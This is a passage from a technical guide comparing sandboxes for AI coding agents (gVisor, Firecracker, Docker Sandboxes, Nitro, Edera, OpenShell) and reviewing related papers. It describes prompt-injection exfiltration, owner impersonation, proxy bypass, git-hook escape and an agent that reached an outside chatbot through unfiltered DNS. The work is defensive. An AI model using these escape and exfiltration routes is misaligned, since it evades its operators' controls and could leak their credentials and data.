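Docker and Sandlock both rely on the host's kernel to enforce their rules. gVisor, an open-source program from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. It runs ordinary container images and needs no virtual machine. Ana could use it by adding `--runtime=runsc` to the command that starts her container. Kubernetes, the usual software for running containers across many machines, has an equivalent setting. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project, uses that setting in one of its examples.

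### A second kernel

The second kernel is the Sentry, a process on the host that does a Linux kernel's work for the programs in the sandbox. When one of them makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry handles it with its own code. gVisor normally intercepts calls with seccomp, which it uses here to redirect calls instead of refusing them. On suitable machines, it can use the processor's virtualization features instead.

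The Sentry can answer some calls without the host. If a test program asks for its own process ID, the Sentry looks it up in a table it keeps for the sandbox. For calls that need data from the disk or the network, the Sentry makes its own host call from a short permitted list. It never forwards the program's call. gVisor's *Security Model* uses Dirty Cow, a well-known Linux flaw, to explain why this helps. To exploit it, an attacker opens a particular system file or makes a particular debugging call, and uses several threads to trigger a race condition in the kernel. In gVisor, those requests go to the Sentry, whose separate code is unlikely to contain the same flaw.

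The Sentry may have flaws of its own. Its developers wrote it in Go, a language that rules out most of the memory errors behind kernel exploits, and they confine it with a seccomp filter, namespaces and very few capabilities. An attacker who takes over the Sentry still has to find a host kernel flaw that can be reached through the system calls the filter allows.

```
Docker container:  agent's code || host kernel -> hardware
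gVisor:            agent's code || Sentry || host kernel -> hardware
```

### One file read and one connection

Suppose a test program in Ana's container reads the file `/workspace/settings.py`.

1. When the container starts, a helper process called the Gofer, which runs outside the sandbox, gives the Sentry handles to the folders that Ana mounted.
2. The program asks to open the file. The Sentry intercepts the call and asks the host kernel to open the file by way of the handle for `/workspace`. From there it cannot climb to a parent folder or follow a link out of the container's files.
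3. The program asks to read the file. The Sentry makes its own read call to the host and passes the data on.

Until 2023, the Gofer opened every file and the Sentry could not open any. gVisor (2023) describes the change to the current default, which made looking up a file's details more than twice as fast and cut the time for more realistic workloads by 12%. But the Sentry's filter now has to permit calls that open files, so security depends more on how Linux separates file trees. Operators can still choose the older arrangement.

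When git contacts the code host, the Sentry assembles the packets with its own network software and writes them to a virtual network card, and the host kernel carries them onward. Because the host kernel doesn't open connections for the program, hostile code can't directly reach the dozens of rarely used protocols that a Docker container can.

gVisor does not judge whether the destination is a good one or ask why a program wants a file, so a token mounted in the container is no safer from a malicious package than it was in Docker.

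### What remains trusted

The guarantee that code in the sandbox cannot read the host's other files depends on a trusted computing base that includes the processor, the host kernel, the Gofer, the sandbox's configuration and the software that starts the sandbox. gVisor does, however, greatly reduce how much of the host kernel hostile code can reach. Ranjan and Voznika (2023), in *Improved gVisor file system performance for GKE, Cloud Run, App Engine*, write that gVisor's threat model assumes a malicious container can take over the Sentry, so the host's safety should not depend on the Sentry alone, although the separation of programs inside one sandbox does depend on it.

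gVisor leaves some threats to other defences. It does not stop side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from the processor's behaviour, and it relies on the host's cgroups to limit resources.

A rewritten kernel can also behave incorrectly. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) compared gVisor with ordinary containers on 74,379 programming tasks. Ordinary containers gave the correct result on 86.78% of tasks, while gVisor did so on 85.18% at first and 86.91% after engineers fixed the problems they found. Many of these problems came from a handful of projects. One bug had made the terminal program tmux occupy almost a whole processor core. On one set of 89 terminal tasks, gVisor still failed two that ordinary containers passed. An operator with unusual software should test it on gVisor before switching.

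gVisor's lack of policy showed in a demonstration by its own developers. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran OpenClaw, the assistant described earlier, inside gVisor and asked it for a screenshot of a website. The chat window could not display the picture, so the agent uploaded it to a temporary image-hosting service and replied with the link. The picture was harmless, but the agent could have sent any other file in the sandbox the same way. Perot and Chen call gVisor "necessary, but not sufficient" for autonomous agents, and they recommend keeping credentials and the policy engine outside the agent's sandbox.

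### Nine agents at a healthcare company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) combines gVisor with the missing policy. It describes nine OpenClaw agents in production at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve major hospital networks. Each agent had its own virtual machine on Google Cloud and used Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Maiti, a vice-president at Commure and founder of nFactor Technologies, designed the defences and also reports the results.

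Much of the threat model comes from a two-week experiment in which Shapira and colleagues attacked OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory. One agent gave 124 email records to someone who had no right to them. Another accepted orders from someone who had changed their display name to the owner's. At a healthcare company, such a mistake could expose patient records and breach HIPAA, the US law that protects them. Maiti sorts the dangers into six groups.

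| Danger | Example | Main control in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed credentials | Any program on the machine can read an agent's keys | A proxy that holds the keys |
| Misuse of commands | An agent runs commands for anyone who asks | gVisor |
| Data leaving the network | A planted instruction tells the agent to send query results to a web address | A list of permitted destinations |
| Forged or planted instructions | A stranger poses as the owner | Labelled messages and written rules |
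| Database access | An agent returns patient records on request | No dedicated layer |
| Inconsistent settings | One machine misses a fix that the others received | An agent that audits the fleet |

*gVisor* is the first of four layers. The design moves the agents to Kubernetes, where each runs in a pod, a group of containers that share a network address.

*A credential proxy* runs in a sidecar, a second container in the same pod. Like the proxy in Docker Sandboxes, it adds the keys to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds them. It also limits the rate, size and destination of requests. An attacker who takes over the agent's container can use the proxy but cannot copy the keys from it.

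*Egress rules* in Kubernetes limit each type of agent to a list of destinations, and block and log all other traffic. Research agents may contact Anthropic, GitHub and the project tracker Linear. Operations agents may contact Anthropic, Slack and Telegram. The lists need updating because large services often change their network addresses. The audit agent might get a credential without going through the proxy, because its list also contains Google Cloud's metadata address, from which software on a cloud machine can usually obtain access tokens.

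*The prompt layer* wraps each incoming message in a record of its real sender and channel, and labels quoted text and tool output as untrusted. The agent also gets five written rules, including one against treating quoted text as commands. Maiti calls this the most brittle layer because it depends on the model obeying instructions. He reports that the labels made the agent less likely to follow planted instructions in testing, but gives no figures.

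The database is the weakest part of the design. Maiti warns that an agent could reveal patient data if nobody restricts which rows and columns it can query, yet none of the four layers imposes such restrictions. If someone tricked an operations agent into posting records to Slack, the agent would be sending them to a permitted destination.

### What ran and what Maiti measured

The abstract describes the architecture as deployed and reports results from 90 days of operation, but the body of the paper calls Kubernetes, gVisor, the credential proxy and the egress rules for each pod "the current migration target". The results come from the older fleet of virtual machines. The first machine image dates from 3 February 2026, only 36 days before the audit on 11 March. The example egress rules also do not match the fleet, since they permit Anthropic's own service and omit Bedrock.

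On the older machines, the company improved the image over three versions. The first, dated 3 February, had no firewall. The second, dated 16 February, blocked incoming connections except for remote administration and tightened the permissions on some credential files. The third, dated 9 March, added logs of outgoing traffic and a domain name filter. The written rules from the prompt layer did reach all nine agents.

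The audit's findings are the paper's real measurements. An OpenClaw agent called Tony logged in to the machines and searched them for exposed keys and unsafe settings. It reported four serious problems on three machines:

- One agent's shell start-up file contained 12 credentials, including a GitHub token.
- On two machines, every user account could read the file that stores OpenClaw's credentials.
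- Another start-up file contained a key for Bedrock.

Automated procedures fixed all four the same day. Four medium-severity findings, all stray credential files, remained open. The other six machines had only low-severity findings or none. The audit took place two days after the third image appeared, so the better image had evidently not cleaned up every machine. Tony itself is a risk, because anyone who manipulated it would gain access to the whole fleet. Maiti restricts Tony's cloud permissions and keeps logs that Tony cannot alter, but acknowledges that the risk remains.

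The claims about stopping attacks are Maiti's judgement. Nobody repeated Shapira and colleagues' attacks against the new design. Instead, Maiti matched each of their 11 case studies to a layer that ought to help. Maiti claims coverage of all 11 in the abstract and nine in the conclusion, but the paper's table shows coverage of eight and partial protection in a ninth. Of the remaining two, one concerns the model provider and the other describes agents helping each other, which needs no defence.

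### Why the same overhead matters more for builds

Maiti reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and makes sequential file reads 20 to 40 percent slower. The paper gives no test method, hardware or file sizes for either figure, so they are best read as estimates.

The network delay hardly matters for an agent that mostly calls a model. Maiti puts the wait for a model's reply at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. In the worst case, a 5-millisecond delay adds 1% to a 500-millisecond wait, and an agent that keeps its connection open incurs the delay only once. Even if the 1% figure were wrong by a factor of three, the conclusion would be the same.

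Maiti dismisses the file overhead because the agents do not read files while they wait for the model, but a coding agent also waits for its builds and tests. If sequential reads take up 15 seconds of a 60-second build, the estimated overhead would add 3 to 6 seconds, or 5 to 10%, and the agent may repeat the build dozens of times. The computing part of the build should take no longer, because gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no added overhead for calculations.

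Sequential reading also poorly represents a build, which opens many small files and writes many new ones. Ranjan (2023), in *Rootfs Overlay*, reports that when gVisor began keeping changes to the container's own file tree inside the sandbox, the time for a stress test full of small file operations fell from 263 seconds to 3. The change also halved gVisor's overhead for a real build of Abseil, a C++ library. Folders mounted from the host do not benefit, and gVisor has to check them for outside changes on each access. Ana would therefore probably get faster builds by copying the project into the container.

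Independent measurements are scarce and inconsistent. In an undated blog post, *a tour of the gvisor front*, a job with about 8,000 reads took 41% longer in gVisor, close to Maiti's upper figure. In a mailing-list thread, *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, a user found gVisor five to six times faster than an ordinary container on a disk test and asked what could explain it. Operators who care about build times have to measure their own builds.

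### ClawLess: permissions that change after a read

Maiti's egress rules stay the same whatever the agent has done, whereas *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that depend on the agent's history. The paper assumes that every agent will eventually turn malicious because agents keep reading unchecked material.

Their model has three scopes: the sandbox for downloaded scripts, the agent, and the monitor that enforces the rules. For each file, process, connection or device, a scope holds some set of the permissions read, write, append, no-execute and visible. "Visible" lets an agent refer to a credential without reading it. One basic rule is that a less trusted scope never holds more permissions than a more trusted one:

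```
P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)
```

Here *P(e, Agent)* means the agent's permissions on item *e*. The list contains "no-execute" rather than "execute" because a more trusted scope should run less foreign code, and the negative form keeps the rule consistent. A solver program checks a proposed configuration against such rules and alerts the developer to any violation.

Another rule covers time. Without it, an operator has to deny the agent either the sensitive file or the network, because an agent with both can leak the file. Lu and colleagues allow both until the agent reads the file:

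```
Read ∈ P(file, Agent, t)  ⇒  □ ¬ Write ∈ P(connection, Agent)
```

The box means "from then on", so an agent that reads at time *t* may not send anything out afterwards. Taken literally, the rule would also cut the agent off from a remote language model. Exempting the model would reopen the route that the attacker used against Claude Cowork.

ClawLess enforces the policy by translating it into rules for individual system calls. The monitor is a user-space kernel such as gVisor, with small programs that check each call as it begins. The published sketch shows the check but not how the monitor stops a call that fails it. The solver's proof covers the policy but not this enforcement code. Lu and colleagues also assume that gVisor and the hardware have no flaws, though they acknowledge that no software or hardware is flawless. ClawLess offers a precise way to write policies, but they report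 no attack tests or speed measurements, so there is little evidence yet about how well it confines a real agent.

### Agyn: an identity for each running agent

An egress rule controls where a request goes, but the receiving service may also need to identify the agent that sent it. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) presents an open-source Kubernetes platform that starts a separate agent for each conversation and gives it a cryptographic certificate. The agent proves its identity when it connects, before any application code runs, and the platform passes that identity to every service behind the gateway. An agent can reach only the services listed in a policy. After five idle minutes, Agyn stops the agent and deletes its identity.

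Agyn puts secrets in the sidecar containers that run the agent's tools. Ana's token would be in the container for the tool that connects to the code host, not in the agent's container. The containers in a pod have separate files and processes and share only an internal network connection, so a compromised tool cannot read another tool's key.

An agent that follows a planted instruction still has a valid certificate. Agyn also keeps the agent's files for the next session, so a malicious script in the working folder would remain after the agent's identity is deleted. The operator chooses the type of isolation, and with ordinary containers, one kernel exploit could expose every secret on the machine. Benkovich and Valkov report no measurements, only a comparison table in which their own product is the only one with every listed feature.

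### Zero trust without a hypervisor, and its gaps

All three designs check identity, destination or permission for each request, and none of them needs a hypervisor to do so. A hypervisor can also be used without these checks. In Maiti's old fleet, a hypervisor separated the agents, each in its own virtual machine, but one machine had 12 credentials in a file that any program on it could read. Tan and colleagues add that gVisor is more practical because it runs inside an ordinary rented virtual machine, whereas the microVM products they considered require a physical machine.

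In situation (a), where a planted instruction misleads the agent, Maiti's proxy would keep Ana's token secret but might still let the agent misuse it. The proxy limits the destination, rate and size of requests, but a public comment on the code host could satisfy all three limits and still reveal private source code.

The sidecar arrangement has two weaknesses in situation (b), where hostile code controls the sandbox. First, Kubernetes applies its network rules to a whole pod, so the agent's container can contact every permitted destination without going through the proxy. A malicious package could therefore upload files to the attacker's own Anthropic account, as in the Cowork attack. Second, gVisor starts a separate Gofer for each container, but all the containers in a Kubernetes pod share one Sentry. An attacker who took over the Sentry could presumably read the proxy's memory, including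 its keys, without attacking the host kernel. Maiti discusses neither problem. Putting the proxy in its own pod, and allowing the agent's pod to contact only the proxy, would address both.

In situation (c), gVisor and the proxy add no protection, because both run on the host that the attacker controls.

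## Firecracker and Edera: a virtual machine for each agent

gVisor protects the host by answering an agent's system calls with a kernel written for that purpose. A virtual machine gives the agent an ordinary Linux kernel of its own and relies on the processor to keep that kernel away from the rest of the machine. Software that fails in gVisor because the Sentry imitates Linux imperfectly should therefore work in a virtual machine.

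### How the processor confines a kernel

Modern processors have a separate mode for guests. In this mode, a guest kernel controls its own programs as usual and can load modules or rearrange its memory. The hypervisor sets which memory and devices the guest kernel can access, and the processor enforces those limits.

For memory, the processor uses two sets of tables. Programs never use the real addresses of the memory chips. Each program has its own numbering, and the kernel keeps tables that translate it. In a guest, the processor translates the result a second time, with tables that only the hypervisor can change:

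```
program's address --(guest kernel's tables)--> guest address
guest address     --(hypervisor's tables)----> real memory
```

This is called second-level address translation. Suppose the virtual machine for Ana's bug-fixing agent has 2 GB of memory. Hostile code that controls the guest kernel can point a program at a guest address of 3 GB, but the hypervisor's tables have no entry there, so the processor stops the guest and transfers control to the hypervisor. Memory that belongs to the host or to another agent has no guest address, so the attacker cannot reach it.

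Each handover to the hypervisor is called an *exit*. Exits also occur when the guest runs certain privileged instructions or accesses a device. The processor saves the guest's state, the hypervisor handles the event, and the guest resumes. Calculations don't require exits, nor do system calls, which go straight to the guest kernel. A test suite that mostly computes therefore runs at nearly full speed, while one that constantly uses the disk or network loses more time.

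The guest kernel also expects to find a disk and a network card. A program on the host, the *virtual machine monitor*, imitates them. If a test program in the guest reads `/workspace/settings.py` from a virtual disk, the following happens:

1. The program makes a system call to the guest kernel. If the guest kernel already has the file in memory, it returns the data and the host takes no part.
2. Otherwise the guest kernel writes a request into memory that it shares with the monitor. The request states which part of the disk to read and where to put the data. The guest kernel then signals the virtual disk, which causes an exit.
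3. The monitor checks the request and has the host kernel read the matching part of a large file that serves as the guest's disk.
4. The monitor puts the data into the guest's memory and signals the guest kernel that it has finished.

Emulated devices are the main route of attack on a virtual machine because the monitor has to interpret requests that hostile code may have written. If the monitor fails to check a length or address properly, the guest might read or change the memory of the monitor, which runs on the host. Each additional device adds code that could contain such a mistake.

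### What Firecracker leaves out

Firecracker is an open-source monitor that runs large numbers of small virtual machines on Linux servers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses it for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for customers. Firecracker depends on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that operates the processor's guest mode. KVM manages the memory tables and receives the exits, while Firecracker imitates the devices.

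A general-purpose monitor such as QEMU has to support desktops and old operating systems as well as servers. Northflank, a hosting company that sells sandboxes, says QEMU emulates hardware including USB controllers, displays, sound cards, PCI buses (the connections for expansion cards) and start-up firmware. Firecracker keeps five devices: a network card, a disk, a direct channel between guest and host, a text console and a minimal keyboard controller. Elsewhere Northflank counts six, adding a "balloon" device that lets the host reclaim unused memory from a guest. An agent that runs builds and tests doesn't need the hardware Firecracker leaves out.

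The guarantee that code in a microVM cannot read the host's files depends on a trusted computing base of Firecracker, KVM, the rest of the host kernel, the processor and the firmware. Code in a Docker container makes system calls directly to the host kernel, but code in a microVM can affect that kernel only through the exits that KVM handles and the work that Firecracker requests on the guest's behalf. Operators can also confine the Firecracker process with the namespaces, cgroups and seccomp filters that Docker uses, so an attacker who took over Firecracker would still face roughly the same restrictions as in a container.

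The processor is on the list partly because guests that share its parts can attack each other through side channels. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that the company never lets different customers' virtual machines share the caches closest to a processor core or run on the same core's threads. Operators who run Firecracker on a private server have to arrange that separation themselves.

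In tests in 2026, ordinary virtual machines were insufficient to contain a cyber-capable agent. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) concluded in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that such containment "won't work", quoting the tester's explanation that there is "too much attack surface", meaning too much code that an attacker can reach. Firecracker did better, according to a passage by the tester that a reader posted beneath Schneier's article. The tester reports that the agent froze the machine through flaws in the Linux kernel but did not escape, and adds that it might have done so with more time. One tester's experience can't establish how strong Firecracker is, but it is consistent with the case for removing devices. The freeze also shows that the host kernel still has to work correctly.

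### What the speed and memory figures exclude

According to the Firecracker project's own website, a microVM boots in less than 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory overhead, and a host can create up to 150 microVMs per second.

The 5 MiB covers only the monitor. Each guest also needs memory for its kernel, its programs and the files it has recently read. If an operator runs 1,000 microVMs and each guest uses 512 MiB, the guests need 500 GiB altogether, while the monitors need under 5 GiB. Containers share a kernel and can also share a single copy of a common file. The host can supply memory as a guest first uses it instead of setting aside the full allowance at the start, but a guest kernel tends to fill spare memory with copies of files and keep them.

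Booting the guest kernel is only part of the wait, because the agent's harness also has to start and the microVM needs the project and its packages. The rate of 150 microVMs per second is for a host starting many in parallel. If each took 125 milliseconds and the host started them one after another, it would start only eight per second.

Reported start-up times for finished products are longer. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* gives hundreds of milliseconds for microVMs in general, and the hosting company Fly.io quotes one to twelve seconds for its service. A provider can shorten start-up by restoring a *snapshot*, a saved copy of a running guest's memory and device state, which skips the boot and any setup completed before the save.

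AWS sells this arrangement as Lambda MicroVMs, according to InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026). Each agent or user session gets its own Firecracker virtual machine, which starts from a snapshot and can keep its state for up to eight hours. At the launch in June, a machine could have up to 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. AWS doesn't charge for computing while a machine is suspended.

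### Docker Sandboxes: a private Docker for each agent

Coding agents often need to build and run containers. Ana's project, for example, might use Docker to start a database for its tests. If her agent already runs in a container, she has to give it extra privileges or access to the host's Docker daemon, and either would largely undo the container's isolation.

Docker Sandboxes avoids the problem by putting a private Docker daemon in each agent's microVM. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that the agent can then build images and start groups of containers without touching the host's daemon. The agent has administrator powers over the private daemon, but they don't extend outside the virtual machine.

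Docker wrote its own monitor for this product. Firecracker requires Linux and KVM, but many developers use Macs or Windows. Docker's monitor uses the hypervisor that each system provides: Apple's Hypervisor framework, the Windows Hypervisor Platform or KVM. The trusted computing base therefore depends on the host system, and it always includes a monitor much younger than Firecracker. Firecracker's figures don't apply to Docker's monitor either, as Docker points out in another post, where it describes microVMs light enough to start "in seconds".

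Docker advertises the design as having "no path back to the host" and "no tradeoff". It supports the first claim by explaining that the operator sets the rules for files, network and secrets before the agent starts, so the agent cannot set its own limits. That is a real advantage, but the claim overstates it. Docker's *Architecture* describes a passthrough for host files and a network proxy that runs on the host, and hostile code can use both as paths to the host without exploiting a vulnerability.

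Malicious code can get out of the virtual machine through a shared folder. If Ana shares her project folder with write access, a malicious package can leave a git hook in it. The hook does nothing to the host while the agent is working, but when Ana later uses git on her laptop, git runs the hook with her permissions, outside the virtual machine. Deleting the sandbox does not remove the hook, because it is in her folder. She can avoid this by giving the agent a copy of the project and reviewing the changes before she copies them into her own folder.

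Podman, a container tool similar to Docker, offers Linux users a simpler arrangement. With the option `--runtime=krun`, it starts each container as a microVM. Fedora Magazine warns that the default memory allowance is too small for some agents, so the guest may kill their programs. It also warns that the microVM starts as root instead of as the user named in the image. Root inside a guest has no special rights on the host, but it can still change anything the operator has shared with write access.

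### Sprites: a computer that the agent keeps

Docker recommends deleting a sandbox when an agent goes wrong, whereas Fly.io thinks a coding agent should keep the same computer between sessions. Fly.io's Sprites are Firecracker virtual machines with permanent storage, as Techzine's *Fly.io puts AI agents in VMs, not containers* reports. A Sprite shuts down when nobody is using it but keeps its files, so an agent can return to a proposed change the next day without reinstalling everything. Fly.io charges for processor time, memory and storage.

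As with Agyn, permanent storage preserves whatever an attacker leaves behind. Sprites offer checkpoints, which are saved states that the user can restore. Restoring a checkpoint works well when an agent has visibly wrecked its environment, but less well against a quiet intruder, because Ana has to notice the problem and then choose a checkpoint from before it began. It also cannot undo what the agent has done through its access to services such as GitHub, which Techzine notes is a remaining weakness of isolated agents.

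### Nitro Sandboxes: a virtual machine beside the rented one

Firecracker needs the processor's guest mode, but companies that run agents in the cloud usually rent virtual machines, most of which do not provide access to it. To use Firecracker, these companies therefore had to rent whole physical servers, which was one reason Tencent's engineers preferred gVisor.

AWS began to relax the restriction in February 2026. Classmethod's *I tried nested virtualization which is now available* describes running Firecracker on an ordinary rented machine, one of several new Intel-based types that allow nested virtualization. With nesting, an exit from the inner guest goes first to the cloud provider's hypervisor, which passes it to the hypervisor in the rented machine. These extra steps slow down work that causes many exits.

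Nitro Sandboxes, which AWS launched in November 2026, avoid the nesting. AWS describes the product as giving each container, Kubernetes pod or similar task "the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine". Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM*, explains that the customer's rented machine starts the sandboxes and gives up some of its processors and memory to them. The sandboxes then run beside the rented machine, and AWS's own hypervisor, called Nitro, keeps them apart:

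```
Nested:           agent's code -> guest kernel || KVM in rented machine || Nitro
Nitro Sandboxes:  agent's code -> guest kernel || Nitro
```

The nested arrangement puts one more barrier than Nitro Sandboxes between the agent and AWS's other customers. Both put one barrier between the agent and the machine its company rents, and in Nitro Sandboxes that barrier is a stripped-down hypervisor that AWS has used since 2017. In most virtual machine systems, software on the host's main processors imitates the network and disk. AWS moved that work to separate Nitro Cards, small computers in the same server, which left the Nitro hypervisor little to do except divide up processors and memory. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes AWS's effort to verify the hypervisor formally, which means proving mathematically that its code meets a precise description of isolation. Such a proof can rule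 out mistakes in the code it covers, but not flaws in the processor.

Adopting the product takes one line in the pod's configuration, and existing container images should run unchanged. AWS charges nothing beyond the cost of the rented machine. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) identifies the sandboxes as Firecracker microVMs and reports their limits from AWS's documentation. A machine can run at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, and the sandboxes cannot use graphics processors. On machines whose cores each run two threads at once, customers get only half the computing capacity, presumably because AWS leaves the second thread idle so that two workloads never share a core. Customers running compute-heavy agents could therefore have to pay for twice as many machines.

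The ordinary mode protects the rented machine from the sandbox. A second, confidential mode also protects the sandbox from that machine's administrators, which matters in situation (c), where the attacker controls the host.

### Edera: a hypervisor beneath the container platform

KVM is part of Linux, so a Firecracker host has a complete Linux kernel below its guests. Edera, a security company, starts from Xen, an open-source *type 1* hypervisor, which runs directly on the hardware. The Linux system that manages the machine runs on top of Xen, in what Edera calls a root zone:

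```
Firecracker:  agent's code -> guest kernel || Firecracker, KVM, host kernel -> hardware
Edera:        agent's code -> guest kernel || Xen, root zone -> hardware
```

Kubernetes can start its containers through Edera instead of the usual container software. Developers keep their images and commands, while each workload gets its own kernel. The trusted computing base still includes the processor, its firmware, Xen, and the root zone, because the root zone allocates the guests' processor time and memory. Edera describes the root zone as hardened. Whether Edera is safer than a well-configured Firecracker host depends on how much software the root zone contains and how much of it a guest can reach.

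Edera's own performance paper, *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), compares the product with Docker, Firecracker, and Kata Containers, an open-source system that runs containers in virtual machines. Calculations ran 2.14% slower in Edera than in Docker, memory operations ran faster, and start-up took 740 milliseconds longer. Edera's overall performance was comparable to that of Firecracker and Kata Containers. Edera did better than both on calculations and memory, and worse on system calls.

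These are the vendor's figures. The weak result may matter most to a coding agent, since builds make very many system calls. The added start-up time is trivial if an agent keeps one virtual machine for an hour, but starting a new one for each of 100 commands would add 74 seconds in total.

### Graphics processors

Most coding agents use a model that runs elsewhere, so they don't need a graphics processor (GPU). An agent that trains models or runs one locally does need one. The usual way to give a virtual machine full use of a GPU is *passthrough*, which lets the guest control the physical device directly.

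A GPU passed through to a guest reads and writes the machine's memory without going through the main processor, so the tables that confine the guest kernel do not confine the GPU. If the guest could direct the GPU to any address, it could use the GPU to read the host's memory. A hardware component called the IOMMU prevents this by translating the addresses that devices use, and the hypervisor sets the IOMMU's tables so that the GPU can reach only its own guest's memory.

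Firecracker omits GPU passthrough to keep its attack surface small. Northflank, which sells sandboxes with GPUs, notes that Sprites and other sandbox services built on Firecracker therefore cannot offer them. Passthrough also makes it harder to fit many virtual machines on one host, because the GPU may write to any part of a guest's memory at any moment, so the host normally has to reserve all of that memory in advance.

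Edera treats GPUs as a main selling point. Its founder Alex Zenla told LinuxInsider that Edera controls the IOMMU from the hypervisor, so it can give a guest a GPU without involving a large monitor such as QEMU. Zenla's argument for isolation rests largely on GPU drivers, many of which are large, closed programs that run with full kernel privileges. A flaw in one can expose all of that kernel's memory. Containers all share the kernel that runs the driver, but with passthrough, the guest that uses the GPU can run the driver in its own kernel, so an attacker who exploits it gains only that guest. The operator must still trust the GPU and its firmware, and must make sure that no customer's data remains on the device when the next customer gets it.

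Some of Zenla's claims go further than the design can support. She says Edera eliminates attacks in which one customer infers another's activity from shared hardware, because every workload has its own kernel and the hypervisor can assign customers to different cores. Separate cores remove an important source of leaks, but they usually still share a larger cache and the connection to memory, so "reduces" would be more accurate. Zenla says "mitigates" when she describes the mechanism. LinuxInsider's interview includes no measurements to support the claim of "near-zero overhead" on GPU work.

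### Traffic through the permitted openings

Ana's agent has to download packages, read the project and send its fix to the code host, so she gives its virtual machine a network card and access to some files. The monitor checks that each request to these devices has a valid form, but it does not check whether the agent should be sending this data to this recipient.

In situation (a), Firecracker would therefore pass the stolen token to the host like any other traffic. It can limit how fast a guest sends data, but a token is only a few dozen characters long, too short for such a limit to stop. The blog KernelTalks warns that Lambda MicroVMs allow outbound internet access by default, so unless the operator changes this setting, a strongly isolated agent can still send data out. Cross (2026), in *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*, says that Nitro Sandboxes also do not stop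 unauthorised outbound calls, and recommends separate network rules.

A microVM alone is therefore not zero trust, because it strengthens the boundary around the agent but doesn't check the requests that cross it. It does give a supervisor a better place to check them. In situation (b), hostile code that controls the guest kernel still has to send its traffic through the virtual network card to the host, unless the operator has provided another route. Docker Sandboxes puts its credential proxy on the host. According to Docker, all of the guest's ordinary outbound connections pass through that proxy, which also applies the network policy.

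Lambda MicroVMs can also run the agent's commands separately from the harness, the program that issues them. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which Anthropic runs the model and the harness on its own servers, and only the tool calls run in the customer's microVM. Hostile code in the microVM cannot tamper with the harness directly, but it can still return misleading output to the model. The customer chooses the microVM's software and network access, and these choices determine whether a misled agent can send data out.

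## OpenShell and Tracekit Box: checking everything that leaves the sandbox

An egress policy sets what may leave a sandbox and where it may go. One overlooked route can defeat it. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) recounts an incident that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that turns host names into network addresses. The sandbox's network filter did not cover DNS.

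OpenShell and Tracekit Box both send an agent's traffic through a checkpoint outside its sandbox. NVIDIA designed OpenShell for companies that run many agents. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that accounts of agents escaping their test environments helped motivate the wider platform. Tracekit Box, a first release from Cygnux Labs, also produces signed evidence of what left the sandbox.

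### OpenShell's four parts

OpenShell is open source and runs existing agents, such as OpenClaw and Claude Code, without changes. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a design that moves OpenShell into confidential virtual machines, describes four components.

- The *gateway* is the only part that users deal with. Through it, Ana creates an agent, sets its policy, hands over its credentials and sends it tasks.
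- The *supervisor* decides on one agent's network requests. It holds the real credentials and opens the real connections.
- The *broker* is a small process inside the sandbox, with no special privileges. It starts the agent, catches its attempts to open connections with seccomp, and limits its access to files with Landlock.
- The *compute driver* creates the sandbox and the supervisor as separate environments, for example two containers. It also blocks every network route out of the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor.

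```
agent -> broker || supervisor -> code host
```

In Maiti's design, the agent's container could bypass the credential proxy because Kubernetes applied the same network rules to both. OpenShell's compute driver prevents this. Hostile code that kills or impersonates the broker can send requests only to the supervisor, which still checks them.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* documents an earlier layout in which the supervisor was easier to attack because it ran inside the sandbox, next to the agent it policed. The second proxy in Claude Cowork's virtual machine has the same weakness.

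How much the newer layout helps depends on what separates the two environments. If both are containers on one machine, a single kernel exploit exposes the supervisor and its credentials. If the agent runs in its own microVM, hostile code that takes over the guest kernel can turn off the Landlock rules, but it still has to go through the supervisor to reach the network. The trusted computing base for keeping Ana's token secret therefore includes the gateway, the supervisor, the compute driver and the host, but not the broker.

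### One HTTPS request through OpenShell

Suppose Ana's agent has fixed the bug and needs to open a draft proposal on the code host. OpenShell has given it a fake token.

1. The agent's program puts the fake token in the request's `Authorization` header, the line that carries proof of permission, and tries to connect to the code host.
2. The broker catches the system call and forwards it to the supervisor.
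3. The supervisor looks for the destination in Ana's policy. OpenShell denies access by default, so a missing entry means a refusal.
4. If the policy has detailed rules for this service, the supervisor checks the request's method, such as fetching or posting. As with Sandlock's proxy, the agent's program has to trust a certificate that lets the supervisor decrypt HTTPS.
5. Once the rules for the network and for the credential both allow the request, the supervisor replaces the fake token with the real one.
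6. The supervisor sends the request over its own connection to the code host and relays the reply to the agent.

The detailed rules can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. NVIDIA supports this for ordinary web requests, the query language GraphQL, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools.

Abdollahi and colleagues warn that a service may accidentally return a credential in its reply, for example by repeating the request's headers. The agent would then have the real token despite the protection.

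OpenShell handles calls to language models separately. The agent sends them to a local address, and OpenShell forwards them to the operator's chosen provider using the operator's key, so Ana can leave the provider's address off the list of permitted hosts. That should close the route used in the attack on Claude Cowork.

### Changing the policy while the agent works

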